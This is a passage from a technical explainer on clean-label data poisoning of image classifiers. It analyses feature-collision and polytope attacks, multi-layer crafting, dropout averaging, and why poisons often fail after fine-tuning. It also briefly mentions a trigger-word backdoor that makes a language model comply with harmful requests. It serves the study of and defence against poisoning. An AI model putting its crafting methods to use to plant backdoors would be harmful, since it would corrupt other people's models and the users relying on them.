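Both effects appear if the change in the target's score is split into two parts. Let w be the frog weights minus the airplane weights in the classifier, and b now the difference between the two constants. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after training on the poisoned data. The target's frog score minus its airplane score then changes by

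[(w₁ − w₀)·φ₀(x_t) + b₁ − b₀] + w₁·(φ₁(x_t) − φ₀(x_t)).

The part in square brackets comes from the boundary, and the last part comes from the target's movement. With a frozen extractor, φ₁ equals φ₀ and the last part is zero, so a successful attack depends entirely on the boundary. In the retrained AlexNet, w hardly changed direction, which suggests that most of the effect came from the last part. The angle alone does not prove this, because a boundary can shift sideways without turning, which changes b but not the direction of w. The drawings are better evidence, since they show the target among the frogs after a successful attack.

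Other differences between the experiments may explain some of the contrast in angles. Shafahi and colleagues trained the classifier on the frozen network from random weights, for 100 passes over 1,801 images at a learning rate of 0.01. In the AlexNet experiment, the classifier was already trained, the learning rate was more than 500 times smaller, and the data included the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The boundary would probably move less under those conditions regardless of the poisons. A reviewer of Shafahi and colleagues' paper called its claims about the two regimes "too speculative" and asked for a comparison of both on CIFAR-10. This objection weakens the claim that retraining every layer kept the boundary still, but it doesn't affect the observation that the target moved.

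Poisons can also move the target without feature collision. Huang and colleagues made five poisons by a different method and plotted the feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. The poisons never landed on the target, or even among the images of its class, yet the target still crossed the boundary.

Further training can move the target back. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), feature-collision poisons gradually lose their effect if the victim later trains the network end to end on new clean data. This protection does not apply when the victim fine-tunes on a set that contains the poisons.

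### How often the attack succeeded

Shafahi and colleagues tried between 1 and 70 poisons, using frog poisons against airplanes and dog poisons against birds. They used 30 randomly chosen targets for each setting. More poisons gave higher success rates. With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, about 60% of the attacks on birds succeeded.

That rate comes from 18 successes in 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Shafahi and colleagues write that the method makes poisoning "reliable", but Zhu and colleagues cite the same result as a sign of how hard the end-to-end case is.

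Shafahi and colleagues then attacked easier targets, the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poison frogs for each. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of random airplanes. They call these targets outliers and argue that a boundary can shift around an isolated image without changing many other predictions. But the boundary hardly moved in these experiments. A simpler explanation is that an airplane with a low confidence score already lies near the frogs, so it doesn't have to move as far.

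With 50 selected targets and 30 random ones, a gap of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Larger experiments by Xu and colleagues support the general pattern, though with a different attack. They trained networks from scratch and used gradient matching, which designs poisons so that training on them changes the weights much as training on the mislabelled target would. The attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on images that clean networks had classified least consistently during training. On the most consistently recognised images, the average success rate fell as low as 47.28% for some choices of the wrong class.

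Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the AlexNet experiment with 50 poisons and a 30% watermark. They drew the targets and classes at random, used ten different pretrained networks and ran 100 trials per setting. Then they changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original set-up with random classes | 92% |
| Airplane targets and frog base images only | 80% |
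| Pretraining with normalised inputs, random crops and flips | 42% |
| The same, with a more common optimiser | 51% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 4% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 steps out of 255 | 7% |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7% |

The original attack did better in this test than in the 2018 paper, where 53% of the random airplanes were classified as frogs. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes instead of 10, which may explain some of the difference.

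The other rows show that the attack was much less successful against stronger victims. The AlexNet networks in the 92% row classified only about 74% of clean test images correctly. Crops, flips and normalised inputs raised their accuracy to between 82% and 86%, and the attack's success rate fell by about half. Almost every attack failed on ResNet-18, a deeper and more widely used network. This fits the argument that the attack needs a network of limited size, because a stronger one may still find features that separate the poisons from the target. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of network size, because AlexNet and ResNet-18 also differ in design and training settings.

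### Whether a visible blend is clean-label

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) bases the term "clean-label" on whether a person would give the altered example the same label. It notes that poisoning papers treat this as a yes-or-no property but in practice limit how noticeable the changes are instead. The two standards differ for a watermarked image, such as a frog with a faint airplane across it. The label is correct if people still call the image a frog, even if they can see that something is wrong with it.

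Shafahi and colleagues believe that their poisons meet the first standard. They write that a 30% watermark is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and that an unsuspecting person would almost certainly label the frogs correctly. They find the airplane noticeable at 50% opacity. They support these judgements with example images, not a labelling test. They concede that the frog poisons do not always look clean and that the dog poisons look better.

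A reviewer of the paper by Shafahi and colleagues warned that a small total change in pixel values does not guarantee that people will miss it. The watermark's change is not small by that measure, since a 30% blend can shift a pixel by as much as 76 steps out of 255. The penalty in the feature-collision formula does not count this shift, because it measures only how far the poison moves from the blended picture, which replaces the base image x_b.

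Schwarzschild and colleagues imposed a limit of 8 steps that also covers the watermark. A 30% blend fits within that limit only where the frog and the airplane differ by less than 27 steps, so the limit must have removed much of the watermark in most pictures. Success fell from 92% to 7%. Shafahi and colleagues had achieved 100% success against the frozen InceptionV3 network under a limit of 2 steps. The networks differ, but the contrast suggests that the end-to-end attack needed changes large enough to see.

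Larger photographs could make the target less conspicuous. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could show the airplane flying in the background of a frog picture, or add the person they want misidentified to a group photograph. The label could still be correct, and the picture would not need a faint overlay of the target. They do not test this idea.

Human inspectors are generally not a dependable defence against poisons. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators examined poisons from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered features and correct labels. That figure covers a range of methods, and an inspector may well do better against a visible blend. Shafahi and colleagues say their poisons are unlikely to raise suspicion as long as the inspector does not know the target and does not see all the poisons side by side. An inspector who compared the 50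 frog images would find the same airplane in each one.

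## Why the retrained feature space is hard to predict

In the AlexNet experiment, the attacker had the victim's exact starting weights, yet ten more passes of training moved the single poison away from the target. The attacker had placed the poison using the old features, φ₀, but the retrained network classifies the target by its new features, φ₁. These depend on the victim's other training images, the optimiser and its learning rate, the order of the images, when training stops, and the poisons themselves. The pretrained weights don't determine these factors, so an attacker who has the weights still can't work out where the target will lie relative to the poisons. This is why Aghakhani and colleagues call the outcome unpredictable even for a white-box attacker.

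The argument takes away the attacker's guarantee, but it does not prove that the attack will fail. Features can move a long way without harming it. Let Δ(x) = φ₁(x) − φ₀(x) be the distance and direction in which retraining moves an image's features. If the target started exactly at a weighted average of the poisons, then the gap between the target and that average after retraining is

Δ(x_t) − Σ_j c_j Δ(x_p^(j)).

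If the target and all the poisons move five units in the same direction, the gap between the target and the poisons' weighted average is still zero. Rotating or stretching the whole feature space also keeps the gap at zero, because a linear map preserves weighted averages. The guarantee breaks when the target moves differently from the poisons' weighted average, though the target may still land on the ship side of the decision boundary.

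### One training step

The chain rule shows what moves the target. After one small step of gradient descent, its feature vector has changed by approximately

−η Σ_i J(x_t) J(x_i)ᵀ g(x_i),

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training examples x_i. J(x) is the derivative of the features with respect to the extractor's weights, and g(x_i) is the gradient of the loss at the features of example i. To derive the formula, note that example i contributes J(x_i)ᵀ g(x_i) to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent adds up these contributions and subtracts η times the total from the weights. Multiplying that change in the weights by J(x_t) gives the change in the target's features.

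The vector g(x_i) points in the direction in feature space that raises the loss on example i fastest, so training pushes that example's features in the opposite direction. For the usual cross-entropy loss, g(x_i) equals Wᵀ(p − y), where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. A poison with a frog's features and a ship's label therefore contributes far more than an image that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty, whose contribution is almost zero because p is close to y.

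J(x_i) has a row for each feature and a column for each weight. Its transpose turns the desired change in the example's features into changes to the weights, and J(x_t) turns those into a change in the target's features. The product J(x_t) J(x_i)ᵀ measures how strongly training on example i changes the target's features. If the two images' features depend on different weights, the product is close to zero, and training on one barely affects the other's features.

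Suppose there is only one feature, which is higher for ships, and η = 0.1. A poison with g = −0.8 and a product of 2 moves the target by 0.16 towards the ships. A clean frog that resembles the target might have a product of 5 but a g of only 0.1, since the network already classifies it fairly well. It moves the target back by 0.05. With one such frog in the training set, the target moves 0.11 towards the ships. With ten, it moves 0.34 away from them, so the direction depends on the victim's clean data even when the poison is the same.

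Applying the formula to the poisons as well gives the change in the gap between the target and their weighted average:

−η Σ_i [J(x_t) − Σ_j c_j J(x_p^(j))] J(x_i)ᵀ g(x_i).

The gap stays closed if the poisons' derivatives average to the target's derivative. But a last-layer attack matches only features, and two images can have the same feature vector but quite different activations in earlier layers. In the two-coordinate example, the frog and the airplane both had a feature of 1, but their derivatives were (0.2, −1) and (0, 1). With a frozen extractor, this difference in derivatives doesn't matter, because training never changes the extractor's weights.

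### What the pretrained weights leave open

A white-box attacker can compute the derivatives of the target and the poisons before training starts, but not the sum, because it includes the victim's own images. The victim also normally trains on small batches, so the total movement is the result of many steps. Each step changes the derivatives and loss gradients for the next, which is why the order of the images matters. Adam, the optimiser used in most of these experiments, complicates the formula further by rescaling each weight's update according to its recent gradients.

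The victim's training settings are hard to guess even for someone who knows the data set. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, drew ten small training sets with the same classes from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, and searched for the best settings for fine-tuning the same pretrained model on each. The best number of passes through the training set ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the pretrained layers ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005, a factor of 25. These training sets had only one image per class, an extreme case, and the best settings would probably vary less for a victim with more data.

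In principle, an attacker who had all the victim's data and settings, including the random seed, could run the training and see the resulting feature space. But φ₁ depends on the poisons, so each adjustment to a poison changes the feature space in which the attacker has to judge it. The attacker would therefore need to repeat or approximate the training while adjusting the poisons.

### Whether a small learning rate keeps the features in place

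One objection is that fine-tuning uses small learning rates to avoid disturbing the pretrained features. If φ₁ is almost the same as φ₀, poisons built on φ₀ should still work after retraining. Aghakhani and colleagues themselves describe the retrained feature space as "(slightly) different".

The poisoning results do not support this. Zhu and colleagues applied Convex Polytope to the last feature layer only and let the victims fine-tune every layer with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001. Almost no attack succeeded, although with frozen extractors the same method had worked on about half the frogs or more for most networks. Aghakhani and colleagues, whose victims used the same learning rate for 60 passes, report a success rate below 5% for the last-layer attack. They do not break that figure down by network and may be restating the 2019 result.

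The frozen and fine-tuned tests differed in more than retraining. The fine-tuned test used 12 substitute models instead of 18, which can't explain the collapse, because Zhu and colleagues also attacked frozen victims with a set of 12 and the poisons still transferred, even to architectures not among the substitutes. The classifier's learning rate is harder to rule out. It was a thousand times lower in the fine-tuned test, so the boundary may have moved less towards the target. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the poisons the fine-tuned networks learned to label as ships.

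Another problem with the objection is that many small steps can move the weights a long way. A victim who halves a small learning rate and trains for twice as long ends up with roughly the same weights. With Adam, even a tiny gradient can move a weight by about the full learning rate in one step, because Adam rescales the gradients.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically that the features of a linear feature extractor, followed by a linear output layer and trained on squared error, change "even with an infinitesimally small learning rate". In that model, J(x_t) J(x_i)ᵀ reduces to the inner product of the two input images, multiplied by the identity matrix. Training therefore changes the features of the training images but not those of an image orthogonal to all of them. Kumar and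 colleagues call this uneven change distortion.

The result matters for poisoning because the victim trains on the poisons but not on the target. In the linear model, the target moves only as far as it overlaps with the training images, so it may move less than the poisons no matter how slowly the victim trains. The theory doesn't determine how large this effect is in a deep network, where a frog target will usually overlap a good deal with the frog images in the victim's training set.

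Kumar and colleagues also measured how far feature vectors moved in a real network, a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned to recognise kinds of animals. They compared images like the training data, such as black bears, with images of other varieties, such as brown bears. The average movement was 0.0188 for the familiar varieties and 0.0167 for the others, a fairly small difference. The classifier's starting point mattered much more. When they trained the classifier alone before unfreezing the rest of the network, the averages fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

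The first-order formula explains the drop. A random classifier gets most images wrong at first, so nearly every training image has a large loss gradient and shifts the features, whereas a trained classifier makes much smaller errors. In the frog-and-ship experiment, the victim's classes match the pretraining classes, so its classifier can start out accurate. A network with about 92% accuracy would still misclassify about 40 of 500 new images, and the five poisons would add more large gradients. Retraining would probably change the features more if the victim started with a random classifier for new classes.

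Even when features move little on average, the poisons' features may move much more, because training responds most strongly to the images that the network gets wrong, and the attacker has designed the poisons to be among them. The AlexNet victim trained at less than a fifth of Zhu and colleagues' learning rate, and its poison still crossed the boundary.

### Measurements of feature drift

Researchers who study fine-tuning often measure feature drift with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to one another. CKA is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from a rotation, a shift and a uniform change of scale, and near 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

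In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) used CKA in a small study of CLIP, a widely used vision model trained on captioned pictures. Xia fine-tuned the model for six passes on four data sets, updating either the whole image encoder or only LoRA's inserted matrices and the output layers. The table gives the average CKA with the pretrained model at the learning rates that scored best on validation images. For LoRA, this rate was always 0.0001.

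| Data set | Learning rate for full fine-tuning | CKA after full fine-tuning | CKA after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00001 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| Pet breeds | 0.00003 | 0.676 | 0.935 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.00001 | 0.743 | 0.945 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.00003 | 0.711 | 0.876 |

The satellite run made only 300 weight updates, at a tenth of the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used, yet it visibly rearranged the features. Zhu and colleagues' rate, 0.0001, was the highest Xia tried. After full fine-tuning on satellite images at that rate, CLIP kept only 3.7% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of photographs. At 0.000003, it kept 55%. CLIP and the CIFAR-10 networks have different designs, so the same rate may not disturb both equally, but 0.0001 is not small for every network.

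*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a larger change, with CKA falling to 0.40 after fine-tuning. It also finds that a penalty on overall drift limits how far the geometry changes but does not control which features change. A victim who adds such a penalty might therefore still change the arrangement of features an attacker relied on.

CKA is an imperfect measure of whether poisons still work after retraining. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns that two layers can have a high CKA and still encode different features. Conversely, stretching the feature space in one direction lowers CKA but keeps the target inside the poisons' convex hull. CKA also summarises a whole set of images, which were clean in these studies, so it could be high even if the features of five poisons moved a lot. The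 measurements do show that ordinary fine-tuning can change features substantially, contrary to the claim that it hardly changes them.

Some of the drift is predictable. In Xia's experiments, the ranking of the runs by CKA hardly changed after the first of the six passes, so an observer could tell early which settings would cause the most drift. Drift also varies with depth. Luo and colleagues find that fine-tuning all parameters makes many tiny adjustments to the weights but reshapes the deep, more abstract features considerably. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, and found changes concentrated in the last third of the network's backbone, with the early and middle layers intact.

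The old features are thus often least reliable to the attacker in the last feature layer. But the robot study also compared four models fine-tuned on different sets of tasks, and their similarity scores were 0.973 to 0.992 even in a late layer. The type of output layer made more difference than the choice of tasks. An attacker who fine-tuned their own copy on similar data might therefore get a useful approximation of φ₁, at least for clean images.

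However, the pattern depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) tested several language tasks using weight updates of different ranks. The rank limits how many independent directions the weights can change in. On two tasks that involve judging whether sentences or questions mean the same thing, the features stayed close to the original at every rank. On sentiment and grammar tasks, the features in the upper layers moved further from the original as the rank increased. An attacker therefore cannot tell how far the features will move just from knowing that the victim uses low-rank fine-tuning.

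### A network that can fit the poisons and keep the target

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the feature space, but they also give another reason why last-layer poisons fail. A network that can adjust every layer may learn to tell ships from frogs despite the altered pixels, so it labels the poisons correctly and still recognises the target. If so, a network with higher capacity, which can represent more complicated distinctions, should resist the attack better.

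Their evidence is how the attack's success rate varied across victims. The attack never succeeded against ResNet50, even though the attacker's substitute networks included that architecture, and it succeeded most often against ResNet18, which they did not include. If an unfamiliar architecture had been the main obstacle, ResNet50 should have been the easier victim. ResNet18 has fewer layers, and Zhu and colleagues expect it to generalise less well.

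With frozen extractors, poisons transferred better to high-capacity networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to SENet18 and MobileNetV2, in a test where the substitutes and victims shared no training images. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks overfit their training data more. Higher capacity may therefore help the attacker when the victim trains only the classifier but hinder the attacker when the victim trains the whole network.

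The comparison between the two ResNets provides only weak evidence, because almost every attack failed. Both networks were tested with the same 50 frog images. Since no attack on ResNet50 succeeded in this comparison, at least six would have had to succeed on ResNet18 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The two networks also differ in more than capacity. ResNet50 is not immune to poisoning, since poisons crafted across several layers succeeded against it in most trials.

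A high-capacity network has more ways to fit a poison through weights that hardly affect the target. In the first-order formula, the product J(x_t) J(x_p)ᵀ can then be small, or can move the target in the wrong direction for the attacker. Features change under both explanations, but for different reasons. General drift could spoil the arrangement during any fine-tuning, even on clean data. If capacity is the problem, the arrangement might survive clean fine-tuning and fail only because the network learns from the poisons.

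An experiment could separate the effect of ordinary drift from that of the network's response to the poisons. A researcher would fine-tune two copies of the same network with the same settings and image order, one on the poisons and the other on the unaltered base images. They would then freeze the clean copy's feature extractor and train a new linear classifier on its features, with the poisons included in the training data. If the attack fails there too, ordinary drift has moved the poisons out of position. If it works there but fails in the poisoned copy, the network's response to the poisons caused the failure.

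A second test would be to repeat the fine-tuning with the images in other orders. If general drift is the cause, the same poisons should succeed in some runs and fail in others, whereas against a network with enough capacity they should fail almost every time. A third test would be to vary the width of a single architecture, which would change capacity with fewer other differences than switching from ResNet18 to ResNet50. Zhu and colleagues report none of these tests.

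The AlexNet experiment gives the capacity explanation some support, since training separated the poison from its target. But it used one poison in a small network, so it doesn't show which cause dominates for five poisons in a ResNet.

The reason poisons fail after retraining matters for judging new attacks. If general drift in the feature space is the main obstacle, an attacker could make poisons more durable by testing them on many differently fine-tuned substitute networks. If the network can learn to separate the poisons from the target, the attacker also has to give the poisons and the target something in common that training can't easily ignore, as the watermark did in the AlexNet experiment.

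### Retraining only some of the layers

A victim can also freeze the extractor's lower layers and retrain only the top few. A poison's features then stay fixed up to the last frozen layer but can change above it. The features the attacker crafted are therefore certain to stay the same only if the attacker built the poisons on a frozen layer.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) varied the number of retrained layers in a related attack. The attacker chooses a small coloured patch and wants the victim to misclassify any image of one class that carries it. The poisons are correctly labelled images of another class. They do not contain the patch, but the attacker alters them so that their features match those of patched images. This is feature collision with a group of images rather than a single target.

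The victim was an AlexNet with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, called fc6, fc7 and fc8. Saha and colleagues made the poisons by matching activations at conv5, the last convolutional layer. In one test the victim trained only fc8, and in the other it trained all three fully connected layers from random weights. The victim learned to tell two ImageNet classes apart, and the results are averages over ten pairs of classes:

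| Layers the victim trained | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| fc8 | 98.4% | 50.4% |
| fc6, fc7 and fc8 | 98.3% | 64.6% |

Training three layers weakened the attack, but the network still misclassified about 35% of the patched images. The results varied between pairs of classes, with a spread of 16 to 18 percentage points around the averages, so it is uncertain how much the attack weakened.

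Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken because features change during fine-tuning. However, conv5 stayed frozen in both tests, so the activations the attacker had matched did not change. If a poison and a patched image had identical activations at conv5, the layers above would give them the same output, whatever their weights. The match was only approximate, and retrained layers can enlarge the remaining difference or draw a curved boundary between the two images. The experiment therefore shows how well the attack works when the matched layer is below the retrained ones. Making the poisons at fc7 and then retraining fc7 would have tested the unpredictability argument more directly, but Saha and colleagues do not report that combination.

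When the victim trains every layer from random weights, none of the layers below the collision are frozen. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes the hidden-trigger method as ineffective in that case. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the pretrained network itself, and reports a similar result for fine-tuning. A trigger optimised only for feature collision did not reach a high success rate after the victim fine-tuned the network.

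The position of the retrained layers can matter more than the total change in the weights. When Xia tuned only CLIP's last block at a learning rate of 0.0001, the encoder's weights changed more than under full fine-tuning at 0.00003. Yet the model kept 83.8% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. The layers below the last block were frozen, so poisons matched at one of them would have kept their activations there. A security assessor therefore needs to know which layers the victim trained and can't infer this from the size of the weight change.

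Freezing layers can hinder an attacker who needs training to change the model's behaviour. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) examines such an attack on a small language model, in which fine-tuning examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger word follows them. The attack succeeded 79.33% of the time after full fine-tuning. Freezing the layers that the paper identifies as critical cut this to 24.67%, while freezing other layers cut it only to 58.33%. In contrast, an attacker who builds poisons on existing image features needs those features to stay as they are.

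## How multi-layer crafting works and what it can guarantee

A poison built on the last feature layer may resemble the target only there. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph so that its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a second photograph. When they reconstructed images from the activations at several depths, the images from lower layers still looked more like the original photograph, and the resemblance to the second almost always began at the chosen layer. A victim who retrains every layer can therefore use the early layers to tell a poison from the target. Multi-layer crafting is meant to prevent this by placing the poisons around the target at several depths at once.

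### Cutting the network into blocks

Zhu and colleagues split each substitute network by depth into n consecutive blocks. In networks similar to ResNet, they split at the pooling layers, which shrink the grid of activations. Let φ₁:ₗ be the first l blocks run in sequence, so φ₁:₁(x) is the output of the first block and φ₁:ₙ(x) is the usual feature vector φ(x). Each φ₁:ₗ is itself a feature extractor, so the attacker can measure at its output how far the target lies from the poisons' convex hull.

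The multi-layer version of Convex Polytope adds up these distances over all depths and all substitutes. It chooses the poisons and the weights to minimise

Σ_l Σ_i ‖φ₁:ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_t) − Σ_j c_{l,j}⁽ⁱ⁾ φ₁:ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_p^(j))‖² / ‖φ₁:ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_t)‖²

Here l runs over the n depths, i over the m substitute networks and j over the k poisons. The weight of poison j at depth l in network i is c_{l,j}⁽ⁱ⁾. As in the single-layer attack, the weights at each depth in each network are non-negative and add up to 1, and no pixel may change by more than ε. If the attacker cuts 12 substitutes into four blocks each and makes five poisons, the sum has 48 terms, each with its own set of five weights.

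Because each depth has its own set of weights, a poison can have a large weight at one depth and a very small one at another. Suppose each activation is a single number. At the first depth, the target is at 4 and two poisons are at 2 and 5, so weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give 4. At the second depth, the target is also at 4 but the poisons are at 3 and 8, so the weights have to be 4/5 and 1/5. Under Convex Polytope, both depths count as solved even though the weights differ.

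Aghakhani and colleagues describe the multi-layer version of Bullseye Polytope in words: the poisons should satisfy the single-layer objective in the feature space of each layer. In the same notation, that means minimising

Σ_l Σ_i ‖φ₁:ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ₁:ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_p^(j))‖² / ‖φ₁:ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_t)‖²

under the same pixel limit. Every poison now has the weight 1/k at every depth in every network.

The denominators now have to balance layers as well as networks, and layers differ greatly in size. An early layer might output 64 grids of 32 × 32 activations, or 65,536 numbers, while the final feature vector may have only 512. After the division, a gap one fifth as long as the target's activation vector adds 0.04 at any layer. Neither formula gives extra weight to the last layer, so minimising the sum can slightly worsen the match there if it improves the match at earlier layers by more.

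### One round of optimisation

Zhu and colleagues alternate between adjusting the weights and adjusting the images. They start with unaltered base images and equal weights. In each round, they run the target and the current poisons through the substitutes and record the activations.

They first hold the images fixed and look for the weights that bring the poisons' weighted average closest to the target. This search is small because each set has only about five weights. It repeatedly shifts the weights to shorten the distance, then replaces them with the nearest non-negative weights that add up to 1. After the first round, it starts from the previous round's weights to converge faster. Zhu and colleagues wrote this procedure out for one layer, but the multi-layer objective requires a search for each depth of each network.

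They then hold the weights fixed and calculate how each pixel of each poison affects the total. This calculation runs backwards through all the substitutes and takes a lot of compute, so they change the images by only one step before returning to the weights. If the step pushes a pixel past the limit, they move it back to the limit. Bullseye Polytope has no weights to find, so each round only updates the images and applies the pixel limit.

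Every term in the sum depends on the same pixels, so a change that improves the match in one network's first block may worsen it in another network's last block. The image step updates the pixels according to the combined effect on all the terms.

### Why several depths might help

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the method, one of which concerns generalisation. A last-layer attack fails when the retrained network labels the poisons as ships but still recognises the target as a frog. A linear classifier trained on an early block's output would separate new frogs from new ships less well than one trained on the final features. Zhu and colleagues therefore infer that training is more likely to draw the target's early features away from those of other frogs, which they call a necessary condition for a successful attack.

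One step of this inference is weak, because the victim passes the early features to later blocks rather than to a linear classifier. Those blocks can learn curved boundaries, so the whole network may still generalise well. "Necessary" is also too strong as a general claim, since attacks on frozen extractors succeed without moving the target. The claim is more plausible for retrained networks, because the target did move to the other class in the successful attacks on AlexNet.

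Their other reason is that different depths act as extra substitute models, so poisons that work on networks of several depths have to rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Sabour and colleagues altered images to match a guide in one network, and other networks misclassified those images 54% of the time on average. But those networks did not usually agree on the guide's class, so an attacker who needs one particular wrong class would want the variety that several depths provide.

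The gain in variety is smaller than the number of terms suggests. Cutting twelve substitute networks into four blocks each gives 48 shortened networks, but the four from the same substitute share layers and weights, because each longer one contains the shorter ones.

The two reasons lead to different predictions for a victim with an unfamiliar but frozen extractor. Extra variety should still help the attacker, but the argument about drawing the target away applies only if the early layers train. Comparing last-layer and multi-layer poisons against such a victim would help separate the two reasons. Zhu and colleagues tested frozen extractors only with last-layer poisons, and their multi-layer results are for fine-tuned victims.

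Aghakhani and colleagues give a different reason for using several layers, which is that the feature space after retraining is unpredictable. However, matching more of the old feature spaces does not by itself make the new one predictable, so this reason also requires an explanation of why the match would survive retraining.

Zhu and colleagues rely partly on research on evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the test image and not the training data. They cite a finding by Tramèr and colleagues (2017) that models trained on the same data tend to share directions in which small changes to an image cause errors. They conclude that small perturbations that transfer to poisoned networks probably exist, and "hopefully" can also move the hull close to the target. Evasion attacks are used on models that have finished training, so the finding does not show that a perturbation will still work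 after a network has trained on it.

### Dropout and averaging over several draws

Memory limits how many substitute networks an attacker can use at once. Zhu and colleagues get more variety from the same networks by leaving dropout on while they make the poisons. In each round, dropout switches off each neuron it applies to with probability p and otherwise multiplies its activation by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.2, an activation of 4 becomes 0 one fifth of the time and 5 otherwise, so its average is still 4. Ten such neurons allow 1,024 on/off combinations, and a real network allows far more. The attacker can therefore test the poisons on slightly different networks each round without storing any new ones.

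Zhu and colleagues show this effect with curves for a single frog, which cannot show how large the effect is in general. Dropout lowered the minimum the feature-collision objective reached on the victims, and it lowered the Convex Polytope objective there considerably. The victims had trained without dropout, so the improvement was not simply due to testing on the same kind of randomised network.

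Dropout switches off a new random set of neurons each time, so the features of the same poison keep changing. Convex Polytope can respond by choosing new weights, but Bullseye Polytope's weights are fixed. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Bullseye's objective varied much more from round to round, which makes it harder for the optimisation to settle.

The remedy is to run the poisons through each substitute R times per round, with a new draw each time, and average the resulting feature vectors. The experiments used R = 3 and R = 5. Using three draws instead of one raised the success rate against fine-tuned victims by 8.5 percentage points. Averaging did not help Convex Polytope, perhaps because its weights already compensate for some of the variation.

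A short calculation shows what the averaging changes. Let G be the gap between the target and the poisons' mean in one draw, with the target's features held fixed. The expected squared length of the gap is

‖E[G]‖² + V,

where E[G] is the average gap over all possible draws and V measures how much the gap varies around it. If the draws are independent, averaging R of them changes this to

‖E[G]‖² + V/R.

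With ‖E[G]‖² = 0.02 and V = 0.09, one draw gives 0.11 and three draws give 0.05. The second term makes each step noisier, but it also penalises poisons that fit the average network while missing many of the individual ones. A very large R would almost remove that penalty, along with part of the variety that dropout was meant to supply.

### What survives the later layers

Placing the target in the poisons' convex hull guarantees misclassification only under the conditions of Zhu and colleagues' proposition, which include a linear classifier. In a multi-layer attack, the layers above each cut are not linear. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Aghakhani and colleagues work out which feature-space conditions still hold after those layers. The analysis below comes from neither paper and relies only on the definitions.

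An exact feature collision does survive, as it would have done above the frozen conv5 layer in Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger test. Split the network at some depth into a lower part h and an upper part F, so that the output for an image x is F(h(x)). If h(x_p) = h(x_t), then

F(h(x_p)) = F(h(x_t))

for every possible F. A victim who keeps h fixed and trains F to label the poison "ship" therefore gets the same label for the target. This assumes that F has no other route to the image. Cutting a ResNet between blocks meets this condition, because its shortcut connections rejoin the main path at the end of each block.

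A near-collision gives no such guarantee. If the two activation vectors differ by 0.01 and each of three later layers multiplies that difference by ten, it grows to 10.

Hull membership can fail even when it is exact, because ordinary network layers can separate a target from the poisons around it, just as a nonlinear classifier can. Suppose that at some depth two poisons are at −1 and 1 and the target is at 0. The target is the poisons' mean, so both polytope objectives are zero. Let the next layer compute the absolute value, which a network can do by adding two ReLU units, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

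|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

Both poisons are now at 1 and the target is still at 0, with no change to any layer below the absolute value. A classifier that labels values above 0.5 "ship" and values below 0.5 "frog" fits both poisons and classifies the target correctly.

Zhu and colleagues' proof for linear classifiers requires the region labelled "ship" to have no gaps between the poisons. At the layer before the absolute value, that region is everything below −0.5 and everything above 0.5, and the target lies in the gap between them.

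A target inside the poisons' convex hull stays inside it through later layers if all the poisons switch the same ReLU units on and off there and the network's other operations are linear. The target then switches the same units, so the layers apply the same linear map plus a constant to all these images, which preserves weighted averages. For instance, with poisons at 1 and 3 and a target at 2, taking the absolute value leaves all three unchanged. Poisons that lie close together are more likely to meet this condition. Polytope attacks are easier to satisfy than a collision because the poisons can spread out, but that spread also makes the target more likely to leave the hull in later layers.

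The attacker has to enforce the hull condition separately at each depth because a target inside the hull at block 2 may lie outside it at block 3. The reverse also happens, because later layers can merge images that earlier layers keep apart. The multi-layer objective covers all the chosen depths, but it is computed with the substitutes' existing weights.

### What survives when every layer changes

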